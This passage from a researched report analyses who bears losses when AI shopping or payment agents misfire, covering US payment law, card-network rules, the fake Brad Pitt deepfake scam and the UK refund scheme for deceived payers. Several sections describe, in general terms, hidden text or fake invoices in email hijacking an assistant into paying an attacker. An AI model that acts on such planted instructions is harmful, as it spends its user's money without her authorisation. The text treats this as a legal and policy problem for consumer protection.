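Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may end up paying even when no thief is involved. Regulation E requires banks to correct "errors", which include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. If an assistant pays a plumber $1,000 instead of $100, Ruth could argue that the transfer was incorrect. Her bank would probably reply that it carried out the order it received. The bank's reading seems more natural to me, since the mistake happened before the order reached it, but it has the awkward result of leaving only Ruth's assistant provider to compensate her.

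Regulation E mostly divides losses between customers and banks, and the company that designed the assistant may pay nothing. But the CFPB also counts a company as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers, even if it does not hold the money. A company whose assistant has a built-in wallet might meet that test, and it would then have to investigate Ruth's complaint as a bank does.

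Regulation E covers only accounts for personal, family or household use, so if Ruth had connected her business account, state law on commercial payments would apply instead. Under that law, Goodwin explains, a bank can generally hold a customer to an unauthorised payment order if it followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

### The same theft on a credit card

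If the assistant instead charges the $1,000 to Ruth's credit card, the Truth in Lending Act applies through Regulation Z. It also limits her loss from unauthorised use to $50, but its test for authorisation is wider, because a card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm that has analysed how agency law applies to AI, explains that apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes the agent may act because of something the principal, here Ruth, did.

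Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But it could matter who the seller is. If the hidden text makes the assistant buy gift cards from an honest shop, the shop sees a valid card and an assistant that Ruth connected, so it can reasonably believe that she approved the purchase. If the seller is the attacker, he knows that she didn't approve the purchase and can hardly claim that she misled him. Her card issuer, which has the burden of proof here too, might still argue that it was misled.

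Credit cards also give Ruth a way to recover her money that does not depend on authority. She can dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the attacker charged her for a laptop that never existed, she has a good claim, and Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice. Visa, Mastercard and the other major card networks go beyond the law by promising that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions.

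| Source of the $1,000 | Ruth's loss if the payment was unauthorised | Ruth's loss if it was authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Personal bank account | At most $50 for a single transfer | $1,000 |
| Credit card | At most $50, usually nothing under network rules | $1,000, unless she can dispute the purchase |
| Business bank account | $1,000 if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | $1,000 |

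The payment method can therefore matter more to Ruth than anything she did wrong, and the assistant may be choosing it. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower fees will send payments through new systems, such as those for stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency like the dollar). It is unclear whether Regulation E covers cryptocurrency payments. Banks have an interest in raising this concern because the new systems compete with them, but a user who asks for the cheapest option probably does not realise that it may mean giving up fraud protection.

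### A bad purchase without a thief

Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every criterion the user specified, but it leaves the passenger an hour to clear customs and check in their bags again. The user could argue that nobody would authorise a ticket they could not use, while the airline could reply that it sold exactly what the agent ordered.

If Ruth paid from her bank account, she would probably have no claim against the bank, because she had given the assistant her login and it bought the kind of ticket she asked for. If she paid by credit card, she could try to dispute the charge, but the airline provided the flight as agreed. Goodwin warns merchants about customers who regret a purchase and falsely claim it wasn't delivered. The merchant bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds, and a merchant with too many disputes can lose the ability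 to accept cards.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes it harder for Ruth to argue that there was no contract. Most states have adopted this 1999 model law, though New York has not. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a human reviewing each action. Two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The shop can therefore rely on an order that Ruth never saw, but the Act doesn't settle whether a hijacked assistant was acting for her.

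Section 10 of the Act lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent avoid the result if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. The rule would help Ruth if she typed 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website that charged her without first showing her the order. It fits badly when her own assistant orders ten, because she didn't make the error and the software that did was hers, not the shop's. She would then have to rely on the general law of mistake.

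Her remaining claim is against the company that provides the assistant. The outcome would depend on what she asked for, how the assistant interpreted it and what records exist. She could also lose the claim under the doctrine of ratification. As Frankfurt Kurnit describes it, a person who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If she notices the short connection, flies anyway and makes the connection, she can hardly demand her money back. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars the company from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

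Few people would sue over one plane ticket. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that consumers could bring many small claims against providers, partly because of the cost and partly because most online services use arbitration clauses that block class actions. So in most such cases, the user will bear the loss without a court finding them at fault.

### Records of what the user approved

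The arguments above depend on what Ruth authorised, and payment companies have begun to record such authorisations. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants contest payment disputes, describes several systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and pay. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google and announced in March 2026, links the user's identity, their instructions and the agent's action in a record that is difficult to alter. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check from an agent's signature that the agent is recognised. The signature is valid only for a particular merchant and a limited time, so a thief cannot copy it and use it elsewhere.

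Visa's protocol identifies the agent, but a hijacked assistant still passes that check. A mandate is more useful to Ruth because it can show that a payment went beyond her instructions.

Suppose she signs a mandate letting the assistant pay her electricity supplier up to $150 a month. A $1,000 transfer to a stranger falls outside it. If the payment system checks the mandate before releasing the money, the attack fails. Otherwise, the mandate is her best evidence that she didn't authorize the transfer. But if she lets the assistant pay any invoice in her inbox up to $1,000, the attacker's fake invoice falls within the mandate, and her signature becomes evidence against her. Narrow mandates protect users but save them less time, and Goodwin concedes that making users review the terms before every purchase would make an agent less attractive.

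Goodwin advises agent providers and merchants to strengthen their defence by recording what the customer reviewed and approved, when, and under what conditions, because a voice command or a ticked box is not enough. Such records would also be fairer to users, since they would show what users had not reviewed.

Visa has gone furthest in turning such practices into rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the October edition of Visa's rules requires a provider to verify the cardholder's identity and obtain consent before acting on payment instructions. The instructions must have an expiry date, the agent may use only criteria the cardholder has set, and a confirmation of each order must remain available for at least 120 days.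 The rules also make the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes.

That last rule is hard to reconcile with the others. When a hijacked assistant pays a stranger, it departs from the cardholder's criteria, so the provider has failed to meet Visa's requirements, yet Visa holds Ruth responsible. She still has her legal rights. The CFPB has said that a network's less protective rules do not reduce a bank's duties under Regulation E, and Goodwin notes that customers can sue a provider for exceeding its authority even if it complied with the rules. Chargeflow suggests that merchants cite Visa's rule when a cardholder claims that an agent acted alone. A customer who did not know her statutory rights might well give up then.

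The required records would also omit the best evidence of a prompt injection. TinyFish observes in a newsletter on agents that Visa's rules require a record of what the network processed but not of the reasoning that led to it. An order confirmation shows that $1,000 went to a certain payee. To prove that a hidden instruction caused the payment, Ruth would need the email and a record of how the assistant handled it, and the provider may be the only one with that record.

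Asking for approval at the moment of payment avoids some of these problems. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, the user approves each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. Visa says its own biometric passkeys link each transaction to a verified user and "their explicit instruction". An assistant with this safeguard could not pay an attacker overnight without the user knowing. The check is strong proof of who approved a payment, but it is no better than a click at showing that they understood it. A user who approves many small payments could also become as inattentive as Claude Code's users did. OpenAI also plans to add spending limits and purchases that users approve in advance, which would again raise the question of how broad a mandate should be.

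### Regulators and courts

Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. In March, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. In September, Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, listed liability among the unsolved problems holding back shopping by AI agents. The same month, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said it was too early for new laws on agents but warned companies against using agents to escape blame. In remarks published by the Bank Policy Institute (2026), Representative Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for when "a payment goes off the rails" because an agent did something unauthorised.

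The Consumer Bankers Association considers new legislation unlikely in the near term and possibly unnecessary, and suggests private network rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks. Network rules helped card payments spread by giving customers more protection than the law required. But the companies that write private rules can also use them to move losses onto customers, as Visa's clause on cardholder responsibility shows.

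On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would let consumers choose whether a shopping agent asks before every purchase, asks only in cases they define, or buys without asking. Consumers would keep their legal rights even if they let the agent buy without asking. The agent's provider would also have to disclose any conflict of interest with the merchant and get confirmation before buying. The relevant article does not cover financial services, so it would do little for someone whose assistant wired money to a thief. In Britain, the Treasury held a consultation on whether the rules on consent and liability for payments need to change for agents. It closed in October, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

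No court appears to have decided who pays when an agent sends money its user did not intend to send. The nearest ruling is about whether Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, could log into people's Amazon accounts at their request to browse and buy. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered a preliminary halt to this access, finding that Amazon would probably win its claim that Comet had entered its systems "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

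If that reasoning stands, a user's consent does not by itself give an agent the right to use an account, and a bank could try to keep agents out in the same way. Goodwin already advises that banks may restrict or forbid agents' use of customers' credentials. A ban would prevent some thefts, but it could also give a bank another argument against a customer who connected an agent anyway. Regulation E should limit that argument, because breaking a bank's terms may be careless, but carelessness does not increase the customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer.

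## A scam victim mocked in public: the false Brad Pitt case in France

Anne Deneuchatel, a French interior designer, lost €830,000 to fraudsters who used AI-generated images to convince her that she was in a relationship with the actor Brad Pitt. She ordered the transfers herself, so they count as authorised payments, and rules like those that would protect Ruth from an unauthorised transfer do not cover them. She was 53 when she told her story on television in January 2025, and much of the audience laughed at her.

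### How the fraudsters built the deception

The fullest account is *French woman duped by AI Brad Pitt faces mockery online* (AI Incident Database, 2025), a copy of a BBC report. Deneuchatel joined Instagram in February 2023. Someone claiming to be Pitt's mother told her that her son needed a woman just like her, and the next day someone posing as Pitt wrote to her. She suspected a fake, but she was new to social media and kept replying. According to *Woman tricked into sending £700,000 to fake Brad Pitt* (Cooper, 2025), they were soon messaging several times a day, and the fraudsters sent her poems and proposed marriage.

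They asked for money only after this. "Pitt" said he had sent her luxury gifts but could not pay the customs charges because his divorce from Angelina Jolie had frozen his bank accounts. Deneuchatel first paid €9,000. Then he told her he had kidney cancer and needed money for treatment, and sent pictures of himself in a hospital bed. A "doctor" emailed her that the actor was fighting for his life. Deneuchatel, who was in remission from cancer herself, thought she might be saving him. She gave the fraudsters all of the €775,000 she received from her own divorce.

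She did check the hospital pictures by searching for them online. She found no copies and concluded that he had taken them just for her. Searching for copies is a sensible test when a fraudster has stolen someone's photographs, because the originals are usually online. A newly generated picture has no original, so the search reassured her even though finding no copies was not evidence that the pictures were real.

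Deneuchatel's daughter tried for more than a year to persuade her that the relationship was a fraud. When magazines printed photographs of the real Pitt with his girlfriend, Ines de Ramon, the fraudsters sent Deneuchatel a fake news report in which an AI-generated presenter announced Pitt's exclusive relationship with someone called Anne. The report calmed her briefly. In June 2024 Pitt and de Ramon made their relationship official, and Deneuchatel broke off contact with the fraudsters. Someone posing as "Special FBI Agent John Smith" then tried to get more money out of her, and she went to the police.

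Press accounts differ on whether the scam led to Deneuchatel's divorce. Free Malaysia Today's *France launches probe into AI Brad Pitt scam* (2025) reported that the false relationship led her to divorce. Mouriquand, in *Viral scam*, a Euronews report on the mockery, wrote that she was already going through a divorce while the fraudsters courted her. Deneuchatel has said that her husband expected her to be content as "a trophy", and that the end of the marriage was the only good thing to come out of the episode. The first version makes her look much more foolish, because in it she leaves a wealthy husband for a film star she has never met.

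### The broadcast and the jokes

The channel TF1 showed her interview on its programme *Sept à Huit* on 12 January 2025. Hundreds of social media users mocked her, many because the hospital pictures looked so crude. A popular radio programme made a sketch about her. The top-division football club Toulouse FC told her on X that Brad would be at its stadium on Wednesday and linked to the ticket page. The club deleted the post and apologised. Netflix France advertised four films with Brad Pitt "for real".

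TF1 withdrew the segment on the Tuesday, saying that the victim's testimony had set off "a wave of harassment", though copies stayed online. The programme had already reported that she was broke and had tried three times to end her life. According to an AFP report carried by Jiji Press, *French woman faces cyberbullying after falling for fake Brad Pitt* (2025), some critics blamed TF1 for failing to protect a vulnerable person who may not have understood what going public would involve. The channel had filmed her openly and shown family photographs. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the programme replied that it deals neutrally with social issues.

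Deneuchatel told a YouTube show that TF1 had left out her repeated doubts about whether she was talking to Pitt. If so, viewers judged her without knowing about those doubts. It is easier to understand how someone was deceived if she had doubts, checked and received a false answer.

A French anti-scam association also mocked her. In October 2025, after she had published a book called *Je ne serai plus une proie* ("I will no longer be prey"), the Réseau Anti-Arnaques (2025) made her the subject of a humorous column about things that annoy it. The column's fictional consumer, Martial, wonders whether she wrote the book to settle scores, to recover her losses through royalties or as therapy. After learning that she hoped to help other victims, he considers publishing his own weekly mishaps as a shopper.

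### Why people blame fraud victims

The criminologist Cassandra Cross described this pattern a decade earlier in *No laughing matter* (2015). She interviewed 85 older people in Queensland, Australia, who had received fraudulent emails, and found that they commonly blamed fraud on the victim's greed and gullibility. Jokes about victims reinforced that view and made it harder for victims to tell anyone. Cross argues that such explanations leave out the offender's skill and persistence.

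The stereotype of the greedy, gullible fraud victim includes a motive that does not fit Deneuchatel. Many frauds offer the victim a profit, but she was paying for a sick man's treatment. The Path Model explains why observers still judge her harshly as gullible. They ask whether she could have prevented the loss, and they answer with hindsight. They learn from the headline that Pitt is fake before they see any messages, whereas she met the evidence over a year and a half, mixed with affection and with replies to each doubt. Blaming her is also comforting, because viewers who think only a fool could lose money this way need not worry about losing theirs.

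The fraudsters deserve far more blame than Deneuchatel, but viewers could not identify them, whereas she had appeared on television under her own first name.

Victims often agree with their critics. *Non-Traditional Costs of Financial Fraud*, published in 2015 by the FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that regulates American stockbrokers, surveyed 600 people who said they had been defrauded. Nearly half blamed themselves, half reported severe stress, and 35 percent reported depression. *Blame and Shame in the Context of Financial Fraud*, a 2022 report by the Foundation and AARP, the American association for older people, criticises everyday language about fraud. Saying that someone "fell for" a scam presents the victim as the one who acted, whereas "a criminal stole her savings" identifies the thief.

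Shame can also keep fraud victims from going to the police. Keith Anderson, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated in 2021 that only about 5 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Shame is one likely reason, but many losses are also small, and many victims expect no help, often correctly. Cross and two colleagues interviewed 80 Australians who had each lost at least A$10,000 to online fraud, and many said that agencies had passed them from one to another or blamed them for the loss.

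When victims stay silent, stolen money is harder to recover because it moves quickly. Marwan Ouarab, a private investigator who worked with Deneuchatel, said he traced her payments into cryptocurrency wallets. He also claimed, in an interview that LADbible reported, that the phone of the man playing Pitt showed 34 victims, and that the man had since started posing as Keanu Reeves. If Ouarab is right, an early complaint by any of the 34 might have protected some of the others.

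### Would a careful person have noticed?

Detection experiments give little general support to what Deneuchatel's critics usually imply, that a careful person would have recognised the pictures as fake. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), 315 people tried to sort real faces from generated ones and were right 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group, given training and feedback, reached 59 percent. A third group rated the generated faces as somewhat more trustworthy than the real ones.

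Fake voices are not much easier to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified clones as AI-generated about 60 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment by Mai and colleagues (2023), 529 listeners detected 73 percent of fake speech clips, and giving them examples beforehand helped only slightly. Voice cloning has improved since then.

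Written messages matter more in this case because the fraudsters won Deneuchatel's trust through months of text. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) compared an AI system with human operators in week-long text conversations with people who did not know which of their contacts was a machine. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46 percent complied with its request at the end, compared with 18 percent for the humans. The study was small and much shorter than Deneuchatel's ordeal, but it tested trust-building, which takes most of the work in a romance scam.

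These experiments do not fully excuse her. Participants in the face and voice studies judged good fakes without context, whereas Deneuchatel saw poor pictures and a story with many warning signs. The supposed Pitt contacted her, a stranger, through someone posing as his mother, never met her, and asked for money the real actor could not plausibly need. Her daughter saw through it. A careful person with no attachment to "Pitt" would very probably have refused to pay.

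But the fraudsters spent their first months creating attachment, and that did not require good pictures. In a separate Spanish case, fraudsters posing as Pitt deceived two women, and police found a diary of the phrases the fraudsters used, according to Fortune (2024). Deneuchatel attributed her state of mind to her marriage: "At one point, it seemed easier to help 'Brad' than to help myself." She had some capacity to prevent the loss, since she could have stopped paying, but much less than it seemed to viewers. Nguyen and colleagues presented mock jurors with a comparable deception, a fake kidnapping, to see how people divide the fault.

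### The missing defendants

Richards, Benn and Zilka reviewed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Deneuchatel's case is number 901. In 9.4 percent of the incidents, about 90 cases, both the developer and the deployer of the AI system were unknown, and 80 percent of those cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people. The study does not give the share of deepfake cases in which both are unknown.

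The numbers come from a database and don't measure how common such harm is. Its entries come almost entirely from English-language news, and a few editors submitted many of them. The pattern still makes sense, because a fraudster can generate a picture with any of dozens of tools and send it from an account under a false name, and the picture may not reveal which tool made it. Richards and colleagues point out that social media companies help hide the makers by letting people post deepfakes without declaring a source.

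The lack of an identifiable company to blame may not fully explain why victims are blamed. In the study, incidents with no known developer or deployer were three times as common among those with a recorded response as in the database as a whole. The responses came from victims, parents, schools and legislators, and some demanded new laws. After fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, police investigated and the local council took up the matter. When the company involved was known, it often did little. Companies that did comment, often only because a journalist or regulator had asked, tended to blame a third party or the user.

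Observers probably treated the schoolgirls and Deneuchatel differently because Deneuchatel paid, while the girls did nothing that could be called a mistake. The absence of a company may leave observers with one fewer party to blame, but they also need something the victim did that they can fault.

The fraudsters may never be held accountable. Police in Réunion, the French island in the Indian Ocean where Deneuchatel filed her complaint, first tried to trace the accounts that had received her money. According to Ouarab, the culprits were three men in their twenties in Nigeria. Nigeria's anti-fraud agency said it could investigate only if someone submitted a petition, according to the Inquirer. Spanish police had more success with their own fake Brad Pitt case because the suspects were in Spain. They arrested five people in Andalusia and recovered €85,000. *The 'fake Brad Pitt' romance scam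 goes to trial in Granada* (García-Trevijano, 2026) reported that 17 defendants were on trial over a total of €314,000, of which the police had recovered roughly a quarter.

### Her complaint against the banks

In February 2026, Deneuchatel announced plans to sue the banks that sent her money. Bidard reports in *Woman defrauded of €830,000 by fake Brad Pitt sues two banks* that she has since filed a complaint against two of them. She accuses them of approving 18 payments without question, although the references on the transfers were bizarre. Kim (2026) quotes two of these references, "William Bradley Pitt surgery" and "William Bradley Pitt kidney transplant", in *French woman in her 50s loses €830,000 to 'fake' Brad Pitt*. No court appears to have ruled on the complaint.

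French law gives the victim narrow grounds for a claim against her bank. On 25 March 2026 the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court, ruled on the case of another woman, who had lost money after making three transfers to a German bank to invest in cryptocurrency. According to Lextenso's legal journal *Droit bancaire* (2026), the lower court had held her bank liable because the transfers were large, unusual for her, sent abroad and took all her savings. It compensated her for the lost chance of making a different investment. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision, holding that a bank must not interfere in its customer's affairs and so has no duty to warn about the risks of an investment when it merely carries out a transfer. It must alert the customer only to "apparent anomalies" that a normally diligent professional would detect.

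The size, number and destination of Deneuchatel's payments would therefore probably not be enough. Her best argument is the references on the payment orders, which bank staff could have read without prying into her affairs. The banks could answer that computers process transfers without reading the references, that many customers pay for a friend's surgery, and that few employees would recognise Pitt's full legal name. They could add that a warning would have changed nothing, because she had ignored her daughter's warnings for a year. That argument might reduce her compensation rather than defeat her claim, since she might have taken a warning more seriously from a bank with no stake in her private life.

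Other victims have had mixed results in seeking refunds from banks. In March 2026, a French court ordered a bank to repay more than €60,000 to customers deceived by fraudsters, according to Journal du Net's *Si vous vous faites avoir par cette arnaque, votre banque vous doit* (2026). But the Paris appeal court refused any compensation to a saver who had sent €121,350 to a fake version of the financial company Revolut, Loupia (2026) reported in November in *Elle perd 121 000 euros dans une arnaque aux faux placements Revolut*. The judges held that Crédit Agricole and Deutsche Bank had to carry out the transfers their customer ordered, and she must pay the two banks €7,500 towards their legal costs. British banks must now refund many deceived payers, so she might not have needed to sue there.

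### Warnings that work

Warnings can help potential victims protect themselves, even if ordinary people cannot reliably recognise fakes and blame drives victims into silence. In *Forewarning reduces fraud susceptibility in vulnerable consumers*, Scheibe and colleagues (2014) telephoned past fraud victims and warned them about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer called them with a mock scam. Those who had been warned were less likely to accept the offer, even when the warning had described a different scam. A warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but its effect faded over the weeks.

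*Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (Burke et al., 2022) found that short online lessons also made people less likely to choose fraudulent investments. The benefit lasted at least three months, but only for people who received a reminder. Both studies measured responses to invented offers, so neither shows directly how much money warnings save.

The most useful advice protects people who follow it even when the pictures are too good to recognize as fakes. Pitt's representative told fans not to answer unsolicited messages, especially from actors who have no social media accounts. People need to hear this advice early, though. Scheibe's participants heard the warning before the sales pitch, whereas Deneuchatel already loved the man she thought was Pitt when her daughter argued with her about him.

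A bank can still step in when a customer makes a payment. AARP trained bank and credit union staff to recognise customers who might be being exploited, and researchers at Virginia Tech reported in 2019 that trained employees saved customers about sixteen times as much money as untrained employees did. If Deneuchatel made her transfers online, no employee would have spoken to her, but software could have searched the payment references and held the transfers until an employee contacted her.

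## Refunds for deceived payers: the United Kingdom's scheme since October 2024

Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms in the United Kingdom have had to refund many customers whom fraudsters trick into transferring money. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the account holder authorises the payment and "pushes" the money to the thief. Under these rules, Anne Deneuchatel might have recovered about an eighth of her losses without going to court. Under American law, a deceived payer generally bears the whole loss.

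Parliament ordered the refunds in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the systems that carry bank transfers, wrote the detailed rules.

### From the phone call to the refund

Suppose a bank customer named Helen gets a call from a scammer using a clone of her son's voice. The caller cries, says he has injured someone in a car crash, and asks for £6,000 for a lawyer within the hour. Helen uses her banking app to send the money to an account at another British bank. That evening she reaches her son and learns that he has been at work all day.

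The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) requires Helen's bank to notify the receiving bank within two hours of her reporting the fraud. The receiving bank may send evidence, but Helen's bank alone decides the claim, normally within five business days. It can pause this period while it waits for information, but it must close the claim by the 35th business day.

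If Helen's bank accepts the claim, it may deduct an excess of up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, she receives £5,900, and her bank can recover half of that, £2,950, from the receiving bank. If it waives the excess, Helen gets the full £6,000, but the receiving bank still owes only £2,950. Receiving firms generally paid nothing before October 2024. The regulator made them pay because they provide the accounts that fraudsters use.

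A customer can claim up to 13 months after the last payment to the fraudster, and a firm must refund up to £85,000 per claim. According to The Paypers, the regulator first set this cap at £415,000 and lowered it after the industry objected. The lower cap still covers more than 99 percent of qualifying claims, but it leaves people who lose their life savings with most of the loss. Deneuchatel, for example, lost €830,000, or about £700,000.

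The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities that were deceived about who would receive their money or what it was for. It applies only to payments made through Faster Payments, which carries ordinary transfers from banking apps, and CHAPS, which carries large same-day payments. It excludes payments abroad, cash, cheques, disputes with genuine sellers and payments to an account the customer controls. If the caller had told Helen to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, move her money there and send him the coins, she would have had no right to a refund, however careful she had been.

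### What the payer has to do

A firm may refuse a claim that falls within the scheme on two grounds. One is that the customer took part in the fraud. The other is that the customer failed to meet the "consumer standard of caution" through gross negligence. The standard has four requirements:

- The customer must have regard to a specific warning from their payment firm or a public authority such as the police, if it clearly says how likely the payment is to be a scam.
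- The customer must report the scam promptly after learning of it or suspecting it.
- The customer must answer reasonable and proportionate requests for information about the claim.
- The customer must agree, if asked, to let the firm report the scam to the police, or report it themselves.

Firms may not add to this list in their contracts. A bank therefore could not make customers responsible for whatever happens on their accounts, as a clause in Anthropic's help pages does. The firm must also prove gross negligence, and its contracts may not shift that burden to the customer. The regulator defines gross negligence as a "significant degree of carelessness", which is worse than the ordinary negligence at issue in most lawsuits.

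Under the refund scheme, Helen loses no more than the £100 excess if she was merely careless, but she can lose the whole refund if she was grossly negligent. Under comparative negligence, a jury might instead cut her compensation by 20 percent for failing to ring her son.

The law firm HSF Kramer (2024), which called the bar for consumers very low and the bar for firms very high, pointed out that only the first requirement concerns what the customer does before paying. Breaking one of the others makes it harder to investigate the fraud or recover the money, but does not cause the original loss. The consumer group Which? argued for a narrower exception, under which firms could refuse a refund only if they had met their own obligations and could prove that the customer's failure contributed significantly to the scam payment.

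Neither the caution standard nor the £100 excess applies to a customer who was vulnerable to the scam. The regulator's definition covers people whose personal circumstances, even temporary ones, make them especially susceptible to harm. An illness or a recent bereavement doesn't automatically qualify someone for the protection, because the firm has to consider how far the person's situation led to the fraud. The £85,000 cap still applies to vulnerable customers.

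### Was Helen grossly negligent?

The Payment Systems Regulator's guidance on the caution standard, *Authorised push payment fraud reimbursement* (2023), requires warnings to be specific to the customer, the scam and the transaction. A firm may not refuse a claim because the customer ignored "boilerplate" text. For example, if a bank's app warns customers that criminals sometimes trick people into sending money, and shows the same screen before most transfers to a new recipient, the bank cannot refuse a customer's claim because she tapped past it. The rule takes account of warning fatigue, which also affects people responding to AI agents' approval prompts.

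The bank's case would be much stronger if Helen had insisted on paying after an employee phoned to warn her. He would have told her that criminals were cloning children's voices, that the receiving account was a week old, and that the bank was almost certain this was a scam. He would also have asked her to ring her son on his usual number, and she would have refused because the voice had told her that the police took his phone.

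Even then, the guidance says the bank should not automatically treat her as grossly negligent. It must consider how specific and how certain the warning was, and both count against Helen. It must also consider how complex the scam was and whether she was "in thrall of a scammer", which counts in her favour. Voice clones usually fooled listeners in Barrington, Cooper and Farid's experiments, even though those listeners were not hearing their own child in distress. If Helen had fallen for similar scams before, that could count against her, but the guidance also says repeated losses may be a sign of vulnerability.

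The bank would also have to explain why it let the payment through. The guidance tells firms to consider whether they should have stopped the payment, and says that talking to a customer does not make the customer solely responsible for judging the risk. A confident warning therefore strengthens the case against Helen, but it also strengthens the case against her bank, because if the employee was almost certain it was a scam, he should probably have held the money.

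I expect Helen would get her refund after the routine screen. After the phone call, an adjudicator could reasonably decide either way, though the burden of proof favours her. If her bank refused, she could complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which would decide what was fair and reasonable.

Her conduct after the payment matters less. She reported the fraud the same day. If she had gone to the police first and told her bank later, the delay would not have been gross negligence under the guidance. A victim who stays silent for months out of shame is in a weaker position, but the firm must still ask why.

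### How much money comes back

Before October 2024, refunds depended on a voluntary code that ten firms had signed. In 2023 these firms refunded 68 percent of their customers' losses, while firms outside the code, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, refunded 17 percent. Payment Expert (2026) reports that among the 14 largest banking groups, the highest and lowest refund rates before the scheme were 61 percentage points apart.

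The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the scheme's first year. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54 percent before the scheme to 65 percent after it began. The regulator itself reports a much higher figure for the 18 months to 31 March 2026, when firms refunded 88 percent of the money, or £316 million (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

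The two figures are shares of different totals. The regulator's 88 percent is a share of the claims that firms accepted as refundable, so it leaves out those they rejected, including for lack of caution. Customers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and about 301,500 qualified. Frontier counted nearly all confirmed fraud over Faster Payments, including transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges that the scheme does not cover. Frontier's 65 percent is the better guide to what a deceived person can expect to get back. A July 2026 press release from the Payment Systems Regulator gives a third figure, 97 percent of claims within the scheme, but does not explain how it fits with the 88 percent.

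Firms rarely refuse a refund because the customer was careless. They gave this reason for 3 percent of claims over the 18 months, and for 2 percent, about 1,700 claims, in the first quarter of 2026. But whether a customer gets a refund can still depend more on their bank than on how careful they were. Frontier found one firm that refused more than a quarter of claims for carelessness and others that never did. Some firms classed 2 percent of claimants as vulnerable and others 38 percent. Overall refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 percent between firms, though part of that gap comes from how firms record their data.

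The 13-month limit may exclude many victims of slow scams. Refundee, a company that represents fraud victims, gave Frontier data on 594 investment frauds, which suggest that victims may take 18 months on average to report them. The limit runs from the last payment, so someone who kept paying for a year has longer to claim, but someone who invested once and waited for a return could easily miss it.

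### Has fraud fallen?

Frontier estimated that the value of APP scams over Faster Payments was about 21 percent, or £73 million, lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. Because there was less fraud to refund, payment firms together paid no more in refunds than before, although their other costs rose by an estimated £44–56 million a year.

The scheme applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Its best evidence that the scheme caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their size cut the rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent, and some did not cut it at all. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, so this pattern alone could mislead, but interviews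 also support a causal link. One firm outside the old code said that the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm then built new detection software and a way to hold risky payments, and its losses were about half the forecast.

Some of the fraud seems to have moved to payments outside the scheme. Reported losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but were already growing before the scheme began. Frontier puts the scheme's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the scheme caused all of the increase in international scams, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the range becomes a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier considers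 even that estimate cautious, because fraud would probably have risen without the scheme as AI tools improved.

Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, point the other way. PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026) reports the figures for 2025, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports those for the first half of 2026. In that half, APP losses rose 22 percent on a year earlier to £316 million, cases rose 25 percent to 138,345, and firms returned 65 percent of the money.

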